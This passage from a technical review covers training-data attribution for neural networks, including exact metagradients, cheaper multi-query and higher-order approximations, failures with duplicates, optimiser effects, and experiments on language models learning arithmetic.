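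Mlodozeniec and colleagues reason that if the scores predicted each run perfectly, a set chosen for that run should have done at least as well as the shared one. This shows that the single-run scores were imperfect. It doesn't show that influence functions are inherently better at predicting averages, because averaging ten sets of scores also removes errors in the scores. Choosing the 5,000 images with the highest scores from one model tends to pick images whose influence the method overestimated.

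Influence functions also fall well short when the target is an average. In Bae and colleagues' tests on clothing images, which averaged over several retrainings, EK-FAC's LDS stayed below 0.5 even with ten models. Those tests removed half the data, so the scores aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's. A fairer test would average both metagradients and EK-FAC scores over the same seeds and compare them with the average result of retraining after small deletions. Ilyas and Engstrom don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of MAGIC's lead comes from fixing the seed.

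## Attributing many behaviours and larger deletions at lower cost

Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge two limits of MAGIC. It needs a separate backward pass for every query, so attributing 500 predictions takes as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, and its straight-line predictions become less accurate as more training examples are deleted. In separate 2026 papers, Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes, and Sam Gunn, a researcher at Berkeley, replaces the straight line with a curve.

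### Measuring several queries in one pass

The metagradients of k queries form a matrix Y with one row per query and one column per training example. Chen and colleagues call it the influence matrix. MAGIC computes it one row at a time.

A backward pass starts from the query's gradient with respect to the final parameters, and every later operation in the pass is linear in that starting vector. Starting from a weighted sum of query gradients therefore produces the same weighted sum of rows. With z for the list of weights, one pass returns

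zᵀY = z₁Y₁ + z₂Y₂ + … + z_kY_k

A developer who only needs to know what drives the average loss over 500 images can find out exactly with one pass. Separate scores for each image are harder to get, because 50 passes give only 50 combinations of 500 unknown rows, one per image.

Chen and colleagues estimate each row by projection, which finds the mixture of the measured combinations that lies closest to it. This requires the dot product of the unknown row with each measurement u. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the data weights, that dot product is

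Y_q · u = ∇φ_q · (Ju)

The vector Ju is the rate at which the final parameters change as the data weights move along u, and it is the same for every query. A single forward-mode pass computes it, which is practical because u is only one direction. Each measurement therefore takes one backward pass and one forward pass, regardless of the number of queries.

### Why the best measurements depend on the goal

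Someone might want the matrix itself, to see which training data have the largest effects overall, or to predict how each query would respond to retraining. These goals conflict, as an invented example with two queries and four training examples shows. Query A's row is (10, −10, 0, 0), query B's is (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), and there is time for only one measurement.

| Measurement | Relative error in the matrix | Correlation with A's row | Correlation with B's row |
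|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| A + 100B | 71% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The plain sum recovers the matrix almost perfectly, because A's row holds nearly all of the matrix's squared length. But the resulting scores for B are useless. Giving B a hundred times the weight makes the scores moderately accurate for both queries, but it also makes the matrix estimate far worse.

The LDS ignores scale and counts every query equally. Chen and colleagues show that if the exact metagradient predicts retraining well, a query's LDS is approximately the length of the captured part of its row divided by the length of the whole row. The error in the matrix instead weights each query by its row's squared length. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the longest of the 1,000 test images' rows was hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and the longest quarter of the rows held 99.2% of the total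 squared length. A method can therefore ignore the other three quarters of the images and still recover the matrix almost exactly.

MAGE is a method for recovering the matrix Y. The ideal combinations would come from Y's singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that hold the most squared length, but computing it requires already knowing Y. MAGE applies the same idea to the query gradients, which are available as soon as training ends, and takes the combinations in descending order of gradient size. This works well if larger query gradients lead to longer rows, and in these experiments the two rankings agreed almost perfectly.

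To achieve a high LDS, SPELL divides each query by an estimate of its row's length, so that queries with short rows count as much as the rest. The estimate is the length of the part of the row captured so far, which tends to be too small. A badly underestimated row could dominate the next measurement, so SPELL sets a minimum length at the tenth percentile. It also begins with at least ten of MAGE's measurements, because the first estimates are unreliable.

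### What the saving costs in accuracy

The table shows results for 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with a random 1% of the training data removed. "Separate queries" means measuring some images one at a time and projecting the others onto the results.

| Method | Matrix error, 50 passes | LDS, 50 passes | Matrix error, 100 passes | LDS, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
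| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Separate queries | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

MAGIC's full calculation, with 500 passes, has an LDS of 0.91, and its predicted ranks explain about 83% of the variation in the actual ranks. SPELL is clearly the best of the practical methods at predicting retraining, but it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy. Its predicted ranks explain about 11% of the variation with 50 passes and 21% with 100. SPELL therefore explains about 14% as much of the variation as MAGIC with a tenth of the passes, and 25% as much with a fifth, so accuracy falls almost in proportion to the number of passes.

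Choosing the combinations better wouldn't help much. Chen and colleagues calculated the scores that SPELL's approach would reach with the whole matrix available in advance, and these were only 0.39 and 0.52. The metagradients of different test images evidently have too little in common for a few combinations to represent them all. Results were similar for the language model trained on TinyStories, where SPELL scored 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, while the full calculation scored 0.995.

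Accuracy falls less when there are half as many passes as queries. With 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SPELL's LDS was 0.59 for the quarter of images with the shortest rows and 0.73 to 0.76 for the other quarters. MAGE scored above 0.9 for the half with the longest rows but 0.35 to 0.37 for the rest.

Fifty passes would take roughly as long as running TRAK or EK-FAC, according to Ilyas and Engstrom's timings. On their CIFAR-10 classifier, the better of those two methods scored about 0.25. SPELL's 0.34 may be a modest improvement, but Chen and colleagues didn't test either method and trained their classifier differently. Someone with a few important queries would do better to use the passes to attribute those queries exactly. In the "separate queries" row, the 50 images measured directly should have an LDS of about 0.91, which implies an average of only about 0.15 for the other 450.

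### Carrying polynomials through training

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, deals with the straight line by computing higher-order derivatives. Let xᵢ be the amount removed from example i's weight, so that 0 is ordinary training and 1 is deletion. The query can then be written as a series:

f(x) = f(0) + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

MAGIC uses only the first sum. The second describes how removing one example changes the effect of removing another, and the third does the same for groups of three.

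The three-step example from earlier shows how to find these coefficients without a backward pass. If a fraction x of the second example's weight is missing, each update becomes

θ ← (0.5 + 0.25x)θ + 0.5(1 − x)

Instead of choosing a value for x, one can keep it as a symbol and store θ as a polynomial:

| After step | θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 0.5x |
| 2 | 0.75 − 0.625x − 0.125x² |
| 3 | 0.875 − 0.625x − 0.219x² − 0.031x³ |

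The x term in the last row is the metagradient's prediction, which is 71% of the true fall. Adding the x² term raises the prediction to 96%, and adding the x³ term makes it exact. The calculation runs forwards with training, so it needs no record of earlier steps.

This becomes impractical with many training examples, because 50,000 examples have more than a billion second-order coefficients. Gunn therefore measures random mixtures of them:

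1. Choose a random direction ψ, a list of n numbers with one for each training example.
2. Train with zψᵢ removed from the weight of each example i, where z is a symbol. Every number in the calculation becomes a polynomial in z, and powers above a chosen order s are dropped.
3. Store the final parameters, which are also polynomials in z.
4. Repeat with k different directions.

To predict a query after deleting a set D, Gunn evaluates the query using the stored polynomials. Let q_r be the resulting coefficient of zʳ for one direction, and let c be the sum of ψ's complex conjugates over the deleted examples. Each direction then gives an estimate of the r-th order term:

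C(n + r − 1, r) · q_r · cʳ

The first factor is a binomial coefficient that corrects for the number of possible combinations of examples. Each direction gives an estimate that is very noisy but correct on average, so Gunn combines the estimates from many directions.

The directions have to be complex for this to work beyond the first order. With real directions, ψ₁²ψ₂² is never negative, so the curvature from one training example would add an error to the estimate for another that wouldn't average out. The random phases of complex directions make these terms cancel on average.

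MAGIC's backward pass starts from a query, so the query has to be known beforehand. Gunn's stored parameters don't depend on any query, so someone can use them later to ask about an output nobody had thought of during training. Chen and colleagues credit Gunn with the observation behind their own forward passes, but they still choose their measurements using a known set of queries.

### The theorem and its stability assumption

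Gunn's theorem has two accuracy settings, ε and δ. When up to d examples are removed, the prediction's error is at most

ε · α(4√d)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α describes how stable training and the query are together. Apart from factors that grow slowly as ε shrinks, the requirements are:

- The preparation takes log(1/δ)/ε² times as much computation as training.
- The results take up as much storage as that many copies of the model.
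- Each prediction takes that many times as much computation as reading the list of deleted examples and evaluating the query once.

Under the theorem, more computation can make the error as small as desired, provided that α is finite. More computation can't reduce MAGIC's error in this way, because its derivative is already exact. But the computation the theorem requires could be enormous. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Gunn's proof uses third-order polynomials and about 83,000 directions, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary training run. Fewer directions might be enough in practice, since the proof has to cover the worst case.

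Stability requires the series' coefficients to shrink quickly. Let T_r be the combined size of all the r-th order coefficients, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares (with the coefficients spread evenly over the possible orderings of the examples). Then f is α-stable if

T_r ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r from 1 upwards. Removing more examples increases 4√d, the value of B in the error bound, so the coefficients must shrink faster for the bound to remain useful. Metasmoothness limits how quickly the metagradient changes, whereas stability limits derivatives of every order. It applies only to the combination of training and query, so the parameters themselves can respond erratically if the query doesn't.

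### The microgpt experiment

Gunn tested the assumption on microgpt, a very small language model that learns to generate names. The model trained for 1,000 steps, one name at a time. As in the MAGIC experiments, training needed some smoothing, so Gunn moved Adam's small constant inside the square root, raised it from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, and replaced the network's kinked activation function with a smooth one.

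The estimated size of the coefficients fell faster than exponentially up to the hundredth order, roughly as the stability assumption requires. Gunn then deleted all 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the loss on the name "max". The linear prediction wasn't accurate enough, but adding exactly computed higher-order terms brought it close to the result of retraining. In the version with 500 random directions, the second- and third-order predictions were also more accurate than the linear one. Its third-order prediction was more accurate than the exact third-order calculation, which Gunn attributes to chance.

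This is evidence that the method can work, but it comes from one deletion and one query on a tiny model. Gunn calls the experiments "extremely minimal" and didn't test how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset. For a single deletion, retraining once would give the exact answer to every query, while the 500 directions took more computation than 500 training runs. The method would save computation only for someone asking about many hundreds of different deletions.

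### When effects should add up

Researchers disagree about how much assuming additivity reduces accuracy. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, give a general reason to expect additivity to hold approximately for random subsets that include each example with some fixed probability. If training on two overlapping subsets would give very similar results, the best additive rule has to fit well.

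To make this precise, they use a number ρ that is 0 for two subsets drawn independently and 1 for two identical ones. Let h be the average product of the two results divided by the average squared result. The share of the average squared result that the best additive rule misses is then at most

(1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

For example, if h is 0.95 when ρ is 0.05, the additive rule misses at most about 5%. The argument treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't depend on the architecture or the optimiser. Saunshi and colleagues estimated that the best additive rule would miss less than a tenth for almost half of 1,000 test examples. The fit was worst for test examples that were hard for the models to classify either way.

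The bound is weaker than it looks because the additive rule includes a constant. Suppose a query's value averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.2 across subsets. Then h is at least about 0.99 even for independent subsets, so the bound limits the rule's error to about 1% of the average squared value. That 1% is about equal to the variance across subsets, so the rule might explain none of the variation. The bound also applies only to the best additive rule, which may not be the metagradient's.

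The approximation can also fail for random combinations if the data come in a few large, interdependent groups. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on combinations of 24 groups of examples. Answering a question required three kinds of fact, and several groups supplied the same kind. On unseen combinations, a linear model fitted to 1,024 retraining results had a normalised squared error of 0.67, while their best model that allowed interactions had an error of 0.07. They designed this task to produce strong interactions, and in a more ordinary fine-tuning task, allowing interactions raised the share of variation explained only from 58% to 67%.

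### Two copies of the same example

Gunn accepts that there are theoretical reasons to expect bounded error for random deletions, but objects that people often want to remove closely related examples, such as all of one artist's work. Duplicates show how badly an additive prediction can fail in such cases. Suppose two identical examples pull a parameter θ towards 10, while weight decay pulls it weakly towards 0. Training minimises

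w₁(θ − 10)² + w₂(θ − 10)² + 0.1θ²

which gives θ = 10(w₁ + w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ + 0.1). With both copies present, θ is 9.52.

| Removed | Actual change in θ | Metagradient prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Both copies | −9.52 | −0.45 |

Removing either copy changes little because the other still holds θ near 10. Removing both leaves only weight decay, and θ falls to 0. Adding the true effects of removing each copy would predict a fall of only 0.87. The error therefore comes from assuming that the effects add, and a more accurate score for each example wouldn't fix it.

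Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version for linear regression. If there are c copies of an example, and each has a leverage of h (its share of the curvature in the direction that matters for it), removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This is always more than c and has no upper limit as ch approaches 1. In the example above, h is 0.476 and the ratio is 22.

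Tests on random deletions would almost never reveal this problem. A random 1% deletion removes both copies about once in 10,000 tries, so a method could have an LDS close to 1 and still be wrong by a factor of 20 about this pair. High scores in the MAGIC experiments are therefore compatible with failures on duplicates, and the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Saunshi and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a model classifies a test example correctly only if it was trained on more than half of a set of related examples. If the set has 20 examples and each is present with probability 0.9, removing any one changes the answer about three times in 100,000, while removing ten always makes the model wrong.

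They also show that the choice of query can restore additivity. A probability levels off near 1, which hides the effect of losing one example when many others support the same answer, while the log-odds keeps rising as the model becomes more confident. In a smoother version of their counterexample, the log-odds depends linearly on how many of the related examples are present, so the separate effects add up exactly. But changing the query doesn't help with the two copies above, where the parameter itself responds non-additively.

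Adding pairwise terms doesn't always help either. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples in a group, based on the curvature of the query. The corrected estimates ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than ordinary influence functions did on all six combinations of dataset and model tested. But the method still assumes that the parameter change from removing a group is the sum of the changes from removing each example. In the example of the two copies, the query is θ, which has no curvature, so the correction would be zero.

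Gunn's series includes the missing interactions, but it converges slowly here. The second- and third-order terms raise the predicted fall from 0.45 to only 1.30, and it takes 48 terms to reach 90% of the true fall. The coefficients shrink too slowly to satisfy the stability assumption, so the theorem gives no bound on the error. Gunn's method can therefore fail on duplicates, as additive methods can, at least in a model trained all the way to its minimum. The "x" names were an easier case, perhaps because microgpt trained only briefly and could learn much of the same spelling from other names.

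Someone who suspects a group of duplicates can retrain once without it, which takes less computation than a single metagradient. Finding the group is harder, because each copy has a low score when the others are present. Hu and colleagues studied a procedure that removes the most influential example, recalculates the scores and repeats. On real datasets, it found groups with more influence than those found by a single ranking, but it can still miss a set of duplicates if some other example has a larger effect on its own.

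## What makes the estimates accurate or inaccurate in language-model training

Exact metagradients ranked random deletions almost perfectly when researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, but little better than chance when others trained a smaller model from scratch. Both groups used MAGIC, so much of the difference must come from how they trained the models. Three studies from 2026 suggest that the accuracy of attribution scores depends mainly on the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of updates.

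### Three kinds of error

Deng and colleagues analysed methods that follow an example's effect through the later updates. They group the errors by cause:

- The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. For example, it may assume the wrong optimiser, learning-rate schedule or batches.
- The method may rely on approximations, such as a straight-line prediction of how the model responds when an example is missing.
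- Rounding, and GPU operations that vary slightly from run to run, add an error of their own. Retraining has the same problem, so a better attribution formula can't remove it.

An estimate can take the batches and learning rates from a log of the training run, but the optimiser is harder to account for. The methods of Hara and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues assume plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

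Deng and colleagues compared the estimates with the measured change in loss at the end of training when they left one example out of one update and kept everything else the same. If the model sees an example in three epochs, this test removes only one of the three appearances, so a good score doesn't show that the method can predict the effect of deleting the example from the dataset.

### Why Adam breaks the plain formula

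The formula for plain gradient descent treats omitting an example as a single change to the parameters. With Adam, omitting the example also changes the running averages m and v, which affect later updates. The change in v depends on the gradient of the whole batch, because Adam squares that gradient before averaging it.

Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for so long that Adam's m and v are both 1, and each update moves the parameter by η. One example then supplies a tenth of the gradient in one batch. The plain formula predicts that the parameter would move 0.1η less without it. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, omitting the example lowers m by 0.01. This shortfall fades by a tenth at each step and shortens the updates by 0.1η in total. The omission also lowers v by about 0.01, so Adam divides by a smaller number and the updates get longer. The increase starts at 0.005η and fades by a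 twentieth at each step, so it also totals about 0.1η. If the later gradients stay at 1, the two effects nearly cancel, and omitting the example makes almost no difference to the parameter's final value.

To include both effects, Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which makes the change in the gradient and tracks what happens to the parameters, m and v together. Let g be the batch gradient and gᵢ the example's share of it. At the step that omits the example, the averages change by

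δm = −(1 − β₁) gᵢ

δv = −2(1 − β₂) g gᵢ

where the multiplication is separate for each parameter. Once the parameters have moved by δθ, every later batch gradient changes by about Hδθ, so the averages change again:

δm ← β₁ δm + (1 − β₁) Hδθ

δv ← β₂ δv + 2(1 − β₂) g Hδθ

The parameters then follow

δθ ← (1 − ηλ) δθ − η [δm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂ δv̂ / (2√v̂ (√v̂ + ε)²)]

Here λ is the weight decay, and the hats mean the same as in Adam's update. The two terms in square brackets are the effects that cancelled in the example.

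MAGIC follows the same paths by automatic differentiation. AdamW-influence instead estimates H from the gradients of individual examples, as Wang and colleagues did, and works backwards through the run once. This gives each training example a vector that can be used for any query. The method takes about three times the memory and computation of the version for plain gradient descent.

Accounting for Adam also requires a different kind of compression, because random projection mixes the parameters together and Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a different number. Deng and colleagues therefore kept only a random selection of parameters. For the language models, they averaged the scores over ten such selections.

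### What matching the optimiser gains

The table shows rank correlations between the predicted and actual effects of omitting training data for two language models. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs on 512 short Wikipedia passages, and Llama 3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, for one epoch on 512 instructions with answers. They tested 50 omissions for each model.

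| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better than the older formula in every row, but it did worse on models trained with plain gradient descent. On a small digit classifier trained that way with a learning rate of 0.001, its correlation was 0.047, against 0.707 for the older formula. The gain therefore comes from matching the optimiser, and AdamW-influence isn't a better method in general.

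Relative improvements are a poor guide to how useful the scores are. The largest in the experiments, 500%, raised the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low to be useful.

The correction also leaves a lot unexplained for Llama. Its run had only 64 updates, and the learning rate was scheduled to rise over the first 100, so the rate never reached the values in the table. Even so, the correlations were well below GPT-2's. Deng and colleagues kept fewer values per selection for Llama, although it is a much larger model, so the compression may partly explain the lower correlations.

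### Why high learning rates and long runs hurt

Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error in the digit classifier came from misjudging how far the parameters would move. Rounding and other hardware effects were part of a small remainder. Deng and colleagues estimate that each later step adds an error to each parameter of roughly

η [‖δθ‖² / √v̂ + (Hδθ)² / v̂]

The straight-line prediction leaves out two terms that depend on the square of the change in the parameters. One arises because the loss isn't exactly quadratic, and the other because Adam squares the gradient.

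Raising the learning rate η tenfold makes the initial change in the parameters about ten times as large. The error at each step scales with η times the square of that change, so it grows about a thousandfold. The predicted effect grows only tenfold, so by this estimate the relative error grows about a hundredfold. Each later step adds more error, so examples from early in a long run are the hardest to score.

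In the GPT-2 results, training for more updates lowered the correlation much more at the higher learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of 256-token passages from 512 to 1,024, which doubled the number of updates from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. In the digit classifiers, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, even at the highest of three learning rates.

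The same trade-off appeared when Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training examples during a run. They scored each candidate by its predicted effect K steps later. A larger K captures more of an example's effect but also adds more error. For the small digit classifier, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001, and 25, the largest value they tried, at 0.0001.

The AdamW-influence paper attributes the remaining error to the straight-line prediction, but the method also approximates the Hessian, which could add error. If the straight line were the only problem, a low enough learning rate should remove almost all the error. For a fully connected network, the correlation reached 0.948 at a learning rate of 0.000001. For a convolutional network, where the calculation ignored some of the parameters, it was 0.791 at 0.00001 and no higher at 0.000001.

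Deng and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to MAGIC. MAGIC differentiates the real optimiser and doesn't approximate the curvature, so it avoids two of these problems. But its predictions are still first-order, and a high learning rate or a long run could make them inaccurate for the same reason.

### MAGIC on a model that is learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models that learned a skill from scratch. Half of the training text came from filtered web pages, and a program generated the other half, which was arithmetic in four formats of equal size:

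- Worked examples set out a problem with two operations and give every intermediate result.
- Verbal procedures describe such a calculation in sentences.
- Code traces write it as a series of assignments.
- Primitive facts give single operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176, and never feed one result into the next.

The training problems combined addition, subtraction and multiplication in five orders, but never addition followed by multiplication. The test had 200 problems of this missing type, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. Models trained on no arithmetic solved none of them. An 86-million-parameter model solved 189 after training on a billion tokens, and a 152-million-parameter model was solving all 200 by the time it had trained on one billion of its three billion tokens.

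The models that had trained on arithmetic learned a narrow skill. They solved up to 99% of a set of simpler problems written in symbols or short verbal commands, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. The query was the loss on the answers to the test problems, and each score was for a block of 512 tokens.

Over the full run of the smaller model, the running derivative overflowed. At the growth rate Lee and colleagues measured, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the limit of the 32-bit format after about 20,000 of the 30,518 updates. The calculation works backward from the end of training, so the blocks from early in the run lose their scores.

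Limiting the size of the derivative removed the overflow but didn't make the scores accurate. One possible reason is that each time the limit shrinks the derivative, all the earlier blocks are scored on a smaller scale than the later ones, so adding up scores from different parts of the run mixes scales. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first-order prediction had become too inaccurate over such a long run. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

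Smoother training didn't solve the problem either. Raising Adam's smoothing constant ε_root to 0.0001 or 0.01 left the model unable to solve a single test problem, so there was no skill to trace to training examples. None of the settings Lee and colleagues tried gave both a model that learned arithmetic and scores that stayed stable for the whole run.

### Scores for short stretches of training

The remedy that worked was to attribute only a short stretch of training. Lee and colleagues took a checkpoint from the larger model's run, trained it for another 100 updates on 25,600 new blocks, and differentiated through only those updates. They repeated each stretch 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time. The table gives the results for eight queries at four points in training.

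| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range across queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The scores were accurate even before the model could solve any problems, because they estimated each training example's effect on the model's loss, which can fall well before its answers become correct.

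A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint did far worse, scoring 0.21 and 0.13 on the two stretches of the larger model where Lee and colleagues tried it. Its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, but they didn't predict the results of retraining. A plausible ranking is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

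However, the accurate scores show how new data would affect a copy of the checkpoint under a different training recipe, not how the original model learned arithmetic. The original run used batches of 64 blocks and a falling learning rate, while the extra stretches used batches of 512, a constant learning rate and text the model had not yet seen. The model's accuracy on the test problems also hardly changed during the extra stretches.

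The scores also don't cover any training before the checkpoint. Lee and colleagues pretrained one of the smaller models on code and another on web text, then gave both an identical arithmetic phase of 800 updates. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. MAGIC's scores for part of the arithmetic phase had an LDS above 0.99 in both models, but they couldn't be used to trace any of that difference to the pretraining text.

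### How the recipe changes accuracy

Lee and colleagues varied the recipe in the 86-million-parameter model to find out when the scores stop being accurate.

| Blocks per update | Updates | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |

With batches of 256, doubling and then quadrupling the number of updates lowered the LDS from moderate or high to about zero. A test with 64 blocks per update scored only 0.08. Larger batches may help because each block then makes up less of an update, so leaving it out changes less. But the tests with larger batches also tended to have fewer updates, and Lee and colleagues don't say which factor matters more. They didn't test 512 blocks with 100 updates in this model, which would separate the two effects.

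The optimiser and its settings also affected accuracy. Without ε_root, the scores weren't finite even for a short stretch of training, while setting it to 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96. The Muon optimiser gave 0.84. In practice, metasmoothness requires enough smoothing for the derivative to be useful, but not so much that the model stops learning.

### Rankings that hold for only one run

Lee and colleagues also compared scores for identical blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or smoothing constant. The rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

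Inaccurate scores are unlikely to explain this, because scores in several of these settings predicted the results of retraining well for their own run. A block's influence apparently changes from one run to another. Attributing a smoother version of an ordinary model may therefore not explain the ordinary model, since changing only the smoothing constant substantially changed the ranking. Even within one run, rankings for different test problems agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.42.

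The type of data was much more consistent. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful, and compared how often each format appeared in each group with its share of the data. In a separate experiment, they deleted one format at a time and trained the larger model for eight more epochs from the checkpoint that solved 17 problems. The last column gives the average over three seeds.

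| Format | Among most helpful, relative to share | Among most harmful, relative to share | Problems solved after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 143.7 |

Deleting the same number of random blocks left the model solving 148 problems. The more extreme a format's score, the more damage deleting it did, though two rankings of four formats would match by chance one time in 24. The test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so some of the worked examples' importance probably comes from teaching that layout.

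Worked examples were common at both extremes because individual blocks could push the loss strongly up or down. Their average score was close to zero and changed sign between stretches of training, so adding up the scores would have suggested that the format hardly mattered. Yet deleting all the worked examples stopped the model from learning the skill. The deletion experiment ran for eight epochs and measured correct answers instead of loss, so it doesn't directly test the summed scores. It does show that scores from a short stretch can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole category of data.

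### Bergson's comparison of methods

Lee and colleagues used Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI. It was the first library to offer public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar.

Quirke and colleagues describe these methods as estimates of leave-one-out effects, but they test them by removing groups of examples. In their comparison on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models, MAGIC did best by a wide margin, followed by SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. The June 2026 version of their paper has a smaller comparison, with 100 groups, that also varies the batch size and how the groups are chosen. They chose one set of groups at random and made the other by sorting the training examples by score and cutting the list into 100 pieces.

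| Batch size | Method | LDS, random groups | Rank correlation, sorted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | MAGIC | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| 256 | EK-FAC | 0.318 | 0.865 |
| 256 | TrackStar | 0.164 | 0.803 |
| 128 | MAGIC | 0.852 | 0.998 |
| 128 | EK-FAC | 0.354 | 0.840 |
| 128 | TrackStar | −0.026 | 0.788 |

When Quirke and colleagues halved the batch size, the number of updates rose from 36 to 73, training became less smooth, and MAGIC's LDS on random groups fell. They had chosen a batch size of 256 because it came closest to the LDS that Ilyas and Engstrom reported, so their result at that size is weak as an independent replication. The larger comparison used batches of only 64, with ε_root at 0.000001, and still reached an LDS of 0.983. Scores can therefore be accurate with small batches, and stronger smoothing may compensate for the smaller size.

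Sorting the examples by score before grouping them makes the test much easier. Suppose a method's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects of single examples, and both follow bell curves. Random groups of 100 will also give a correlation of about 0.3. In sorted groups of 100, the examples have similar scores and their individual errors average out, so the correlation rises to about 0.95. Quirke and colleagues reproduced this gap in a similar simulation. EK-FAC or TrackStar may therefore be good enough for dropping the worst tenth of a dataset, even though neither can reliably identify which single document caused an output.

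The order of the weaker methods depends on the test. EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* reports results for a training recipe from Bae and colleagues' SOURCE paper. The methods had to predict the outcome of retraining on random halves of the data with five seeds. SOURCE had a clear lead over EK-FAC in the single-run test, but here their LDS scores were almost equal, at 0.476 and 0.468 (each ±0.015). The two tests differ in the seeds, the share of data removed and the length of training, and any of these could explain the change.

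The Bergson documentation lists MAGIC's correlation with retraining as above 0.9 when training is well behaved. It gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for methods that need less computation, such as EK-FAC and TrackStar, which use as much as one or two training runs.

### Checks before trusting a score

Some problems can be ruled out without retraining. Path-following methods need records of the training run, and the software has to cover the relevant parameters. For example, Bergson doesn't cover some expert layers in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

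The gradients should be repeatable. According to Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, some models give inconsistent gradients for the same example when it is processed alongside others, because fast implementations of attention don't always return identical results. Bergson has a diagnostic that finds the least demanding setting that fixes this. The choice of setting can affect running time. Collecting gradients from 500 documents with a billion-parameter model took 46 seconds at the usual precision, 132 at full 32-bit precision and 51 in a faster 32-bit mode.

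A user then needs to test the scores by retraining with the same recipe and number of updates as the run in question. An LDS from another recipe is a poor substitute, because the results changed sharply with batch size and training length. Twelve retrained models are too few, because chance alone gives a rank correlation a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with about 0.15 for 48 models. Retraining can take a lot of computation even for a short stretch of training. Each set of 48 checks on the 152-million-parameter model processed about 40% as much text as the model's whole original run.

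The groups left out in the test should also resemble the data the user is thinking of deleting, since accuracy on a random 1% doesn't carry over to a whole category of data. If the decision concerns a model that hasn't been trained yet, the user should score the data again with a different seed and rely only on patterns that appear both times.

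## Which examples score highly, and what happens when people act on the scores

After testing a set of scores against retraining, a researcher still has to interpret the top-ranked examples and decide what to do with them.

### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers, add sourced passages about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used MAGIC to test whether these passages influence a language model. They combined 118 of the group's edits with 118 random passages of other Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on all 236 for one epoch of 59 updates. They used 80 queries about animal welfare in connection with particular companies and politicians, and another 90 about the same names but on unrelated matters, such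 as how many stores a supermarket has.

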